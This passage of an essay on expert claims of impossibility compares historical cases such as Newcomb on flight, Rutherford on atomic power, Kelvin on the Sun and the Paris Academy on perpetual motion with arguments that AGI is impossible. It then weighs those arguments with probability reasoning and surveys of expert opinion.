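Newcomb knew that speed helped. In a longer version of his argument, in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906), he wrote that a flat wing ten feet square could support a man at a few hundred feet a second. He then asked how the pilot would stop, since a pilot who slowed down would begin to fall. He also thought any engine failure would be fatal.

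But an aeroplane without power can glide. Just before landing, the pilot raises the nose to maintain lift as the speed drops. In the 1890s the German engineer Otto Lilienthal made about 2,000 glides under wings that carried his full weight. In 1896 Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, flew a steam-powered model more than half a mile. It weighed about 25 pounds, which is far heavier than anything a watchmaker would build.

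Newcomb's law also applied only to larger copies of the same design. He conceded this when Alexander Graham Bell pointed out that a designer could change the model, but he still thought that carrying a man would take a new metal or some new force. His example was a metal sheet twenty metres by twenty and one millimetre thick that weighed no more than a ton and was as stiff as a board. An aluminium sheet of that size weighs about 1.1 tons, so it mainly lacked the stiffness. The Wright brothers got stiffness from a wooden frame braced with wire and covered with cotton cloth. Their aeroplane had 510 square feet of wing and weighed about 600 pounds without the pilot. It first flew on 17 December 1903, eight weeks after the magazine *The Independent* published Newcomb's second article on the subject.

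In his most famous sentence, from the 1906 book, Newcomb wrote that "no possible combination of known substances", machinery and force could carry people long distances through the air, and that this had been demonstrated as completely as anything in physics could be. By then the Wrights had flown 24 miles without landing. When Harry Atwood flew from St Louis to New York in stages in 1911, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* reminded readers of what Newcomb had written.

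He did allow for exceptions, such as a substance a hundred times as strong as steel or a way to reverse gravity. The Wrights needed neither, so even his qualified claim was false.

### Rutherford, Szilard and atomic energy

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, reviewed research on splitting atoms at a meeting in Leicester. He said that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for power was "talking moonshine", according to *The Times* as quoted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011). *Nature*'s report *Atomic Transmutation* (1933) gives the phrase as "the merest moonshine". Another version limits the remark to the means and knowledge then available, so we cannot be sure whether Rutherford meant "never" or "not by this method".

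*The Times* also gave Rutherford's reasoning about beams of protons. A nucleus has a positive charge and repels protons, so almost all of them miss. A proton that splits a lithium nucleus releases about 17 million electronvolts, far more than the 0.7 million or less that it carried. But if only one proton in ten million splits a nucleus, the experimenter puts in up to 7 trillion electronvolts to get 17 million back. Rutherford called this a very poor and inefficient way to produce energy. He was right, and nobody has built a power station that works this way.

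The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, then living in London, read a report of the talk and thought of another method. Neutrons have no charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction would spread by itself, splitting one nucleus, then two, then four. After 80 doublings it would reach about 10²⁴ nuclei, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates the idea to 12 September, the day after Rutherford spoke, though Nuclear Secrecy, a blog on the history of nuclear weapons, says the exact timing is disputed.

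Szilard knew of no element that behaved like this. The patent he applied for in 1934 relied largely on beryllium and on clusters of neutrons that nobody had observed. Nuclear Secrecy argues that dismissing the patent was reasonable at the time because it lacked the essential ingredient. In late 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence that neutrons split uranium nuclei, and other physicists soon showed that each split releases more than two neutrons on average. The first reactor ran in Chicago on 2 December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's talk.

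Rutherford may not have believed what he said. According to Backreaction, the historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford saw how neutrons might release nuclear energy but played down the prospect because he feared a terrible weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also reports that he feared the release of this energy before people had learned to live in peace. If Jenkin is right, the remark is weak evidence of how well experts judge what is possible.

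### Kelvin and the age of the Sun

Kelvin's estimate of the Sun's age is a better example of careful reasoning that went wrong. If the Sun were a burning lump of coal, it would last only a few thousand years. The most powerful source of heat Kelvin knew of was gravity, which releases energy as matter falls together. A rough version of the calculation divides that energy by the rate at which the Sun gives out heat and light:

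*t* ≈ *GM*²/(*RL*) ≈ 3 × 10⁷ years.

Here *G* is the gravitational constant, and *M*, *R* and *L* are the Sun's mass, radius and power output. In 1862 Kelvin concluded that the Sun had probably shone for less than 100 million years and almost certainly for less than 500 million.

Gravity could not have powered the Sun for longer than that, but the Sun is 4.6 billion years old. It shines by fusing hydrogen into helium, a process physicists worked out only in the late 1930s. Kelvin did mention possible "sources now unknown to us" when he predicted how long the Sun would last. He also had a warning, because geologists thought rocks had taken much longer to form than his figures allowed. He was slow to accept the new physics. The physicist Sir Oliver Lodge suggested in a letter to *The Times* that Kelvin would change his mind about radioactivity if he read the evidence. According to *Atomic Transmutation*,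 Kelvin replied that he had read Rutherford's book on the subject and remained unconvinced.

### Failures of nerve and failures of imagination

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke sorted such mistakes into two kinds in *Hazards of Prophecy* (1962). A failure of nerve occurs when the necessary facts are available but the forecaster will not accept what they imply. A failure of imagination occurs when the forecaster reasons correctly from the known facts, but vital facts are still undiscovered and the forecaster does not admit that they may exist.

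Clarke counts Newcomb's mistake as a failure of nerve, because engineers had already published the basic facts of aeronautics. He counts Comte's and Rutherford's as failures of imagination. Kelvin's estimate belongs with these, although he mentioned the possibility of unknown sources.

Clarke's categories are useful, but the cases fit them less neatly than he suggests. He blames Newcomb for cowardice, although Newcomb seems to have trusted his calculation and overlooked what gliders had shown. Clarke also says nobody could have imagined the spectroscope. Yet Fraunhofer had published his dark lines two decades before Comte wrote, and in the 1820s the astronomer John Herschel had suggested identifying substances by the colours they give to flames. Comte had some of the clues, though nobody had yet put them together.

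Clarke then proposed as a law that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he says something is possible, and "very probably wrong" when he says it is impossible. Clarke was partly joking, since he added that in physics "elderly" means over thirty. He gave a few striking examples but did not count how often such scientists had been right.

Comte, Newcomb, Rutherford and Kelvin each reached a wrong conclusion because they relied on an incomplete list. Comte's list covered what light could reveal, Newcomb's covered materials and designs, Rutherford's covered the reactions he knew, and Kelvin's covered the known sources of heat.

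### Impossibilities that have held

In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine perpetual motion machines, or methods for squaring the circle, doubling the cube or trisecting an angle. It had seen many proposals but had no proof that they must all fail. Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that nobody can double the cube or trisect every angle with ruler and compass, and Ferdinand von Lindemann proved the same about squaring the circle in 1882. Physicists established the conservation of energy in the 1840s. The Academy was right on every point, so a claim of impossibility can be correct before anyone can prove it, but the later proofs and tests justify our confidence in it now.

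A typical perpetual motion machine is a wheel with hinged weights that swing outwards on one side, which seems to make that side permanently heavier. An engineer could look for the flaw in each new wheel, but the conservation of energy makes this unnecessary. A machine that has returned to its starting state has given out exactly as much energy as it took in, so a wheel that drives a mill without any supply of energy must slow down. The law applies to every arrangement of levers, magnets and materials, including those that nobody has thought of. (Some proposed machines would instead run by turning the heat of their surroundings entirely into work, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids.)

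Radium put this law to a serious test. It gives out heat year after year with no visible fuel, and Newcomb wrote in his essay on flight that it seemed "almost" to embody perpetual motion. Physicists then found that the energy comes from changes in its nuclei and that the supply gradually runs down. Kelvin's estimate of the Sun's age had relied on a list of energy sources, so the discovery of nuclear energy helped to overturn it. The conservation of energy survived because it applies to any source.

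Trisection shows how a theorem can cover every method. Starting from a given length, a ruler and compass can produce only lengths that people can calculate with addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots. To divide an angle of 60° into three, someone would have to construct *x* = cos 20°, which satisfies

8*x*³ − 6*x* − 1 = 0.

This equation has no fraction as a solution, and Wantzel showed that square roots can never solve a cubic equation of this kind. So no sequence of lines and circles will work. The proof rules out only exact trisection, however. Some angles, such as 90°, are easy to trisect, and anyone allowed to make two marks on the ruler can trisect any angle. In this report's terms, Wantzel proved "not by this method" for a method he had defined completely.

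Relativity rules out signals faster than light if no effect can come before its cause. Suppose someone could send a signal at speed *u*, greater than the speed of light *c*. An observer moving in the same direction at more than *c*²/*u* would find that the signal arrived before it left. For a signal at twice the speed of light, that threshold is half the speed of light. Two people moving apart could then arrange for a reply to arrive before the question was sent. In 2011 physicists in Italy reported that neutrinos from Switzerland, after travelling 730 kilometres, seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. Most physicists expected an error, and the team traced the result mainly to a badly connected optical cable.

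In each of these cases, the claim specifies exactly what cannot happen and rests on a theorem or a heavily tested law that covers every method, including unknown ones. A law of physics could still turn out to be wrong, but unless it does, no new design can get around it.

### Is AGI like a perpetual motion machine?

In the University at Buffalo's announcement of their book, *Routledge publishes book by Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe* (2022), Landgrebe and Smith say that AGI is mathematically impossible, much as perpetual motion is physically impossible. The announcement acknowledges that sceptics have been wrong about technology before, for example about space flight, but says that the case against AGI rests on mathematics.

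An inspector can test a claim of perpetual motion precisely by measuring the energy that goes into the machine and the energy that comes out. General intelligence has no such measure. Landgrebe and Smith define it partly by whether a machine copes about as adequately as people do, and reasonable judges may disagree about what counts as adequate.

Their argument also does not cover every method. As Rapaport objected, it reviews the available methods one by one, like Newcomb's list of materials. Their demand for mathematics more far-reaching than calculus resembles Newcomb's demand for a substance a hundred times as strong as steel. The comparison does not prove them wrong, but it suggests that someone might make the discovery they think unlikely, or that engineers might succeed without it, as the Wrights did.

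The biggest difference is that nature contains no perpetual motion machines. A single natural object that did work forever without using energy would refute the law. Thermodynamics also applies to living things, so a horse needs food to work just as an engine needs fuel. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain is a physical system with general intelligence. Their prohibition therefore has to apply to everything people build but not to anything that grows, and no known law of physics makes that distinction.

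Arguments that start from a real theorem come closer to the standard, but their conclusions go beyond what the theorems prove. Lucas and Penrose must also assume that people know their own reasoning is consistent, and the Ingenia theorem applies only to methods that must learn far more than human behaviour.

Claims about particular methods resemble Rutherford's claim about proton beams. Jaeger could be right that algorithms will never have general intelligence even if someone builds an intelligent machine out of something else.

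### The predictions that people remember

A list of failed predictions makes experts seem wrong more often than they are. Suppose experts declare 1,000 different things impossible and are right about 900 of them. The 100 mistakes could fill an entertaining book, but few people would want to read about the other 900. Someone who knew only the book might conclude that experts are always wrong about what is impossible.

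People quote Newcomb only on aeroplanes, and such lists leave out two judgments he got right. In the 1901 article he sided with the scientists who thought it absurd to try to make rain by exploding dynamite in the sky, an experiment that Congress had paid for in Texas. In the essay on flying machines he dismissed the idea of making a balloon float by pumping the air out of it, since no known material was both light enough and strong enough to resist the pressure outside, and nobody has flown one since.

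He also warned against the argument that "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible". He was right about this too, because the argument would support any claim. *Historical Perspective*, a page that retells Newcomb's mistake about flight, appears on a website named after Bessler's wheel. The wheel was a supposed perpetual motion machine of the early eighteenth century, and the Wrights' success does not make it more plausible.

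Forecasts that a technology would soon arrive have often failed as well, and a collection of them would make optimists look as foolish as the sceptics in Clarke's examples. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades, but there is still no fusion power station supplying electricity. In 2020, according to the University at Buffalo, Elon Musk said that AI would surpass human intelligence within five years. Five years later, AI systems still could not do many jobs that people do.

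### Birds and brains

The comparison with flight appeals to supporters of AGI because brains exist now, as birds did before aircraft. Newcomb denied that birds proved anything about human flight. A bird has its own brain and muscles, he wrote, whereas a flying machine would have to carry a man as dead weight and use clumsier engines. No known flying bird was as heavy as a man. He was right that a flying sparrow does not prove that something a thousand times heavier can fly.

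Fossils that a student found in Texas in 1971 have since filled that gap. They belong to *Quetzalcoatlus*, a flying reptile that probably weighed around 200 kilograms. The existence argument never had a similar gap for intelligence, because the human brain already has the intelligence that engineers hope to match. In this respect, the argument is stronger than it was for flight. But brains do not show that digital computers will work, just as birds did not show which materials and engines would.

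Supporters also point out that aeroplanes do not flap their wings, and infer that a thinking machine need not copy the brain. Around 1800 the English engineer George Cayley discovered that a fixed wing could provide lift while something else provided thrust, although a bird's wings do both. Intelligence might not divide into separate functions as conveniently. Dreyfus and Jaeger, for example, think that it cannot be separated from a body.

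The builders of aeroplanes also had a simpler goal. They wanted to carry people through the air, and anyone watching could tell whether they had succeeded. No aircraft can do everything a bird does, which includes landing on a twig, finding food and raising young. Building AGI is closer to building the whole bird, because an AGI would have to handle the full range of intellectual tasks.

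## How much confidence a "never" can bear

A person who finds an argument for "never" convincing still has to decide how sure to be of its conclusion. Even if the conclusion is that AGI is strictly impossible, anyone who thinks the argument might contain a mistake should also think AGI might be possible.

In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) examine how the chance of a flawed argument affects estimates of disaster risk. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is seriously flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Ord and colleagues point out that the same applies to a report that calls something impossible, because its reasoning may be wrong.

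For machine intelligence, the formula is

P(never) = P(never | sound) × P(sound) + P(never | not sound) × P(not sound).

An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. If an argument concludes "never", then P(never | sound), the probability of "never" given that the argument is sound, is 1. An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, so P(never | not sound) can be greater than 0.

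### Where arguments go wrong

Ord and colleagues distinguish mistakes in a general theory, in the model that applies it to a particular case, and in the calculations. When American physicists tested the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb in 1954, they expected a blast equal to 4 to 8 million tons of TNT, but it was equal to 15 million. The physicists understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy.

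Some arguments for "never" also combine sound mathematics with a doubtful model. A reader can be certain of Gödel's theorems, or of the mathematics behind the Ingenia theorem, and still doubt what they imply about people and machines.

Repeated checking can make confidence in an impossibility very high. Mathematicians have had since 1837 to find an error in Wantzel's proof about trisecting angles. A single expert argument deserves less trust. The RHIC, an American particle collider, ran for five years with a gap in its safety argument. The argument relied on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth or the stars. But if such collisions usually destroyed planets, only people on planets that happened to survive would be around to consider the evidence. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed the gap in 2005, and the estimated risk was still tiny after they corrected for it.

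### Five premises at 90%

Landgrebe and Smith's argument, in its simplified form, has five premises. Suppose a reader thinks each is 90% likely to be true, independently of the others. The chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Suppose the reader also sees a 10% chance of "never" if the argument fails, perhaps because of an obstacle nobody has noticed. Then

P(never) = 1 × 0.59 + 0.10 × 0.41 ≈ 0.63.

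So someone who finds every premise very plausible should be only about 63% confident in the conclusion. To reach 99%, they would have to be about 99.8% sure of each premise.

The premises may not be independent. The chance that all five are true could be as high as 90% if they tend to be true or false together, and as low as 50% if no more than one can be false at a time. The total then lies between 55% and 91%, still short of 99%.

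An argument also cannot be more likely to be sound than its weakest premise. Many readers will agree that the brain is a complex system but doubt that emulating it is the only way to build an AGI. A reader who gives the second claim a 40% chance of being true can give the whole argument at most a 40% chance of being sound.

Nobody can measure these probabilities, and Ord and colleagues accept that people can usually estimate them only crudely. The calculation is still useful because it shows which levels of confidence are consistent with each other. They also apply it to their own paper, working out that a reader who gave their method only a 10% chance of being right should still raise the estimate of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

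### Can several weak arguments make a strong case?

The sceptic's best reply is that only one of the several arguments for "never" has to be sound. If five independent arguments each have a 20% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

It is legitimate to offer a second argument in case the first is wrong. Two physicists did this in 2008 to defend the safety of the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva. They argued that any tiny black holes the collider made would evaporate. They also argued, from the survival of very dense stars, that any that didn't evaporate would grow too slowly to endanger the Earth.

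But the sum can include only arguments that conclude "never", and most arguments against machine intelligence conclude something narrower. Penrose's applies only to computers. Jaeger expects any AGI to come from a biological laboratory. The Ingenia theorem concerns learning from records of human behaviour, and Searle's Chinese Room puts no limit on performance. That leaves mainly Landgrebe and Smith, and the dualists who say no machine could have what a non-physical mind supplies.

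Campero and colleagues examine fourteen objections to machine consciousness and class six as claims that consciousness in a digital system is strictly impossible. They say explicitly that they are not offering a "strength in numbers" argument.

Some of the arguments also share an assumption. Denning, Jaeger, and Landgrebe and Smith all doubt, for different reasons, that training can prepare a machine for situations nobody has spelled out in advance. If it can, all three arguments are weakened, so treating them as independent exaggerates their combined strength.

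Other arguments contradict each other. Dembski denies that the mind is a physical mechanism, while Landgrebe and Smith say that people consist entirely of matter. They cannot both be right, but a sceptic can still use one as a fallback for the other, as the physicists did with black holes. The dualist argument covers the case in which the mind is not physical. Penrose's covers a physical mind that no computer can simulate. Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can obtain an adequate model of the brain, and that could be true even if the mind is computable. One reader might assign these chances:

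| Case | Chance of the case | Chance of "never" in that case | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mind is not physical | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| The mind is physical but not computable | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| The mind is physical and computable | 70% | 10% | 7% |
| Total | 100% | | 19% |

The reader gives "never" only a 50% chance if the mind is non-physical, because some dualists, such as Chalmers, expect machines to match human intelligence anyway. The chance is 20% if the mind is non-computable, because engineers might build a device that uses the same process as the brain.

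Even if this reader were certain of "never" in the cases where the mind is not physical or not computable, the total would be only 37%. To reach 90%, the reader would also need to put the chance of "never" at 86% in the case where the mind is physical and computable. A committed dualist can reach 90% more easily, by being 95% sure that the mind is not physical and 95% sure that this rules out AGI, but then nearly all of the confidence comes from one argument.

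Together, the arguments more strongly support the narrower claim that no digital computer will ever have general intelligence, because Penrose's and Jaeger's arguments apply fully to that claim. To conclude that no machine ever will, a sceptic must also show that nobody will ever build a different kind of machine that has it.

### "Inevitable" and "certainly possible"

Supporters of AGI have to accept the same limits on confidence. Ord and colleagues note that doubts about an argument lower very high estimates just as they raise very low ones.

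The existence argument depends on the premise that the brain is a physical system. Someone who is 95% sure of this cannot use the argument to become 99% sure that physics allows machine intelligence. And even if physics allows it, people still have to find out how to build it.

"Inevitable" is an even stronger claim, because it also requires that no war, disaster or ban stops the work for good. Suppose someone gives a 95% chance that physics allows AGI, a 90% chance that people could then learn to build it, and an 85% chance that nothing would then stop them. Multiplying these gives about a 73% chance of AGI, which makes it likely but not inevitable.

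Supporters can also say that only one of several methods has to work, such as learning from data, copying the brain, artificial evolution or growing living tissue. Four independent methods with a 30% chance each give a 76% chance of at least one success. But these methods share assumptions too, and all four fail if intelligence depends on a non-physical mind that people cannot supply.

### The burden of proof

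Each side often says that the other has the burden of proof. A sceptic can fairly demand evidence from a company that says AGI has arrived, or from anyone who says it is inevitable. But a lack of evidence for those claims does not show that AGI will never exist. "Never" is a claim about every machine that anyone could build, and it needs its own support.

The more confident a claim is, the more support it needs. Someone who gives "never" a 50% chance only has to show that the considerations on each side are about equal, while someone who gives it 99% needs an argument with almost no chance of a flaw. Someone with no good argument either way can decline to choose. Comte advised this in doubtful cases but failed to do it himself.

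### How many experts say "never"?

People who expect AGI often say that most experts reject "never". Surveys give this some support, but the answers depend heavily on the question.

The most direct evidence is more than a decade old. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) report a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people, of whom 170 replied. Those invited were participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited AI researchers. They were asked when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, assuming that nothing seriously disrupted science. For probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, each respondent could name a year or tick "never".

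| Probability that such a machine exists | Respondents who ticked "never" |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2 (1.2%) |
| 50% | 7 (4.1%) |
| 90% | 28 (16.5%) |

The 16.5% who ticked "never" for 90% thought the chance of such a machine would never reach 90%, but they might still have thought it 80% likely. About one in twenty-five respondents leaned towards "never", ticking it for 50%. Only two thought the chance would never reach 10%.

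In the same survey, 17.8% of respondents, about thirty people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim" when asked which research approaches might contribute most to such a machine. Yet only two ticked "never" for a 10% chance. Some respondents must have been inconsistent or have understood the questions differently.

An earlier poll found far more support for "never". In 2006, fifty years after the workshop that gave AI its name, the organisers of a conference at Dartmouth College asked when machines would be able to simulate learning "and every other aspect of human intelligence". According to Müller and Bostrom, 50 of the 123 people who answered (41%) chose "never", and another 41% chose more than fifty years. The wording may partly explain the difference. Someone who expects machines to do most jobs may still doubt that they will reproduce every aspect of human intelligence,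 especially if that includes feeling.

The largest later survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, gives no figure for "never" in its main results. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's answers. This curve always approaches 100% over time, so it cannot represent any chance that AGI never comes.

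A newer survey leaves more room for doubt. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked a panel whether most of its members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals on nearly all the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) both gave this an 80% chance. The remaining 20% covers AGI after 2100, disagreement among the panel about whether AGI exists, and "never".

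Sceptics often cite a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reports that 76% of 475 AI researchers thought scaling up large language models was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, a series of online notes, describes the question more broadly, as being about scaling current approaches. Under either description, the result supports "not by this method" rather than "never". The survey report, AAAI (2025), says in its chapter on robots and other embodied agents that there seem so far to be "no intrinsic obstacles" to human-level performance. The 76% may also come from fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Only 31% chose embodied AI, for example.

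### Surveys about consciousness

Philosophers are more divided, but the surveys of them are about consciousness rather than intelligence. In 2020, philosophers answered a survey question about which groups have at least some conscious members. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 39% of the 1,092 who answered accepted or leaned towards including future AI systems, 27% rejected or leaned against including them, and the other third took neither side. Only 3% favoured including the AI systems of the time, and 82% were against it.

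In the same survey, 67% of philosophers agreed with Searle that the Chinese Room does not understand Chinese, many more than ruled out conscious machines. The survey also found that 32% leaned towards a non-physical view of the mind, although many such views are compatible with conscious machines.

A more recent survey asked experts about digital minds, meaning computers that have experiences. Lucius Caviola, the social scientist behind the survey, says in PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds?* that the respondents included specialists in digital minds, philosophers of mind, AI experts and superforecasters. Few people who think digital minds are impossible would specialise in them, so the sample probably over-represents people who think they are possible. Caviola says his own estimates are perhaps slightly lower than the survey's.

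### What agreement among experts can show

These surveys support a limited version of the claim that experts reject "never". Few AI researchers chose "never" when asked about machines doing human jobs. More philosophers accept than reject the view that machines could be conscious, but those who accept it are not a majority.

The surveys also show that no argument for "never" has convinced the field. Mathematicians who study Wantzel's proof accept its conclusion. We would expect researchers who understood an equally good proof that AGI is impossible to accept it, even if they disliked the result. But many respondents may never have read Penrose or Landgrebe and Smith, so their answers do not show that they have found a mistake in those arguments.

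The samples may be biased. People who think machine intelligence is impossible have less reason to become AI researchers, and those who do may ignore a questionnaire about when it will arrive. Dreyfus told Müller and Bostrom, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". Of the 170 replies they received, 72 came from participants in the AGI conferences. 
Among those participants, 65% answered, compared with 10% of the Greek association. Müller and Bostrom wrote personally to 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. Nothing in those answers suggested that people who had not replied expected machine intelligence later, but three answers are too few to settle the question.

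Grace and colleagues took more care, paying people to take part and revealing little about the subject in the invitation. Only 15% of the researchers they contacted took the survey, but the team found no response bias large enough to change the results much.

Their data also give a reason to put little weight on experts' dates. The forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines could do all tasks by 2047, but put the same chance of all occupations being automated at 2116, even though a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. People who named a year for a given probability also expected machines to master all tasks in 17 years, compared with 34 for people who gave a probability for a given year. Grace and colleagues conclude that the researchers they surveyed are experts in AI but not in forecasting.

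Schwitzgebel argues in *AI and Consciousness* that we do not know whether AI systems will have genuine experience. If he is right, a survey of experts can show how their opinions are divided but not which opinion is correct.

### What would count as evidence for "never"?

Long failure would be some evidence. Suppose a woman gives "never" a 20% chance and thinks that, if AGI will ever exist, there is an 80% chance of it arriving by 2100. If 2100 comes without AGI, her confidence in "never" should rise to

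0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.20) ≈ 56%.

This is a large change, but it would not justify certainty. It would also mean little if people had stopped trying.

The evidence for a "never" would be better if very different machines all stopped improving at the same tasks, despite more data, computing power and practice. That might mean there is an obstacle none of the methods could avoid. Researchers would still need to explain why it stops every machine but not people.

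Brain research could also help the sceptics. If neurons behaved in ways that the known laws of physics do not predict, the dualists' case would be much stronger. If that behaviour were also non-computable, Penrose's case would be much stronger too. The sceptics would also gain support if an emulation of an animal's brain matched every measurement of its neurons and connections but did not behave like the animal. Present models of the roundworm are too incomplete to provide this evidence.

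The most convincing evidence for a "never" would be a theorem or a well-tested law that covers everything people could build. It could not rule out all intelligent physical systems, because the human brain is one.

Defenders of "never" seldom say what would change their minds. Landgrebe and Smith come closest. They predict that machines will fail on material absent from their training, but they name no score that would refute this. Jaeger's narrower claim is easier to test, because an AGI running on an ordinary computer would refute it. An audit that found no hidden humans controlling a generally intelligent machine should count against Dembski. If no success by a machine would lower a person's confidence in "never", failures by machines should not raise it.
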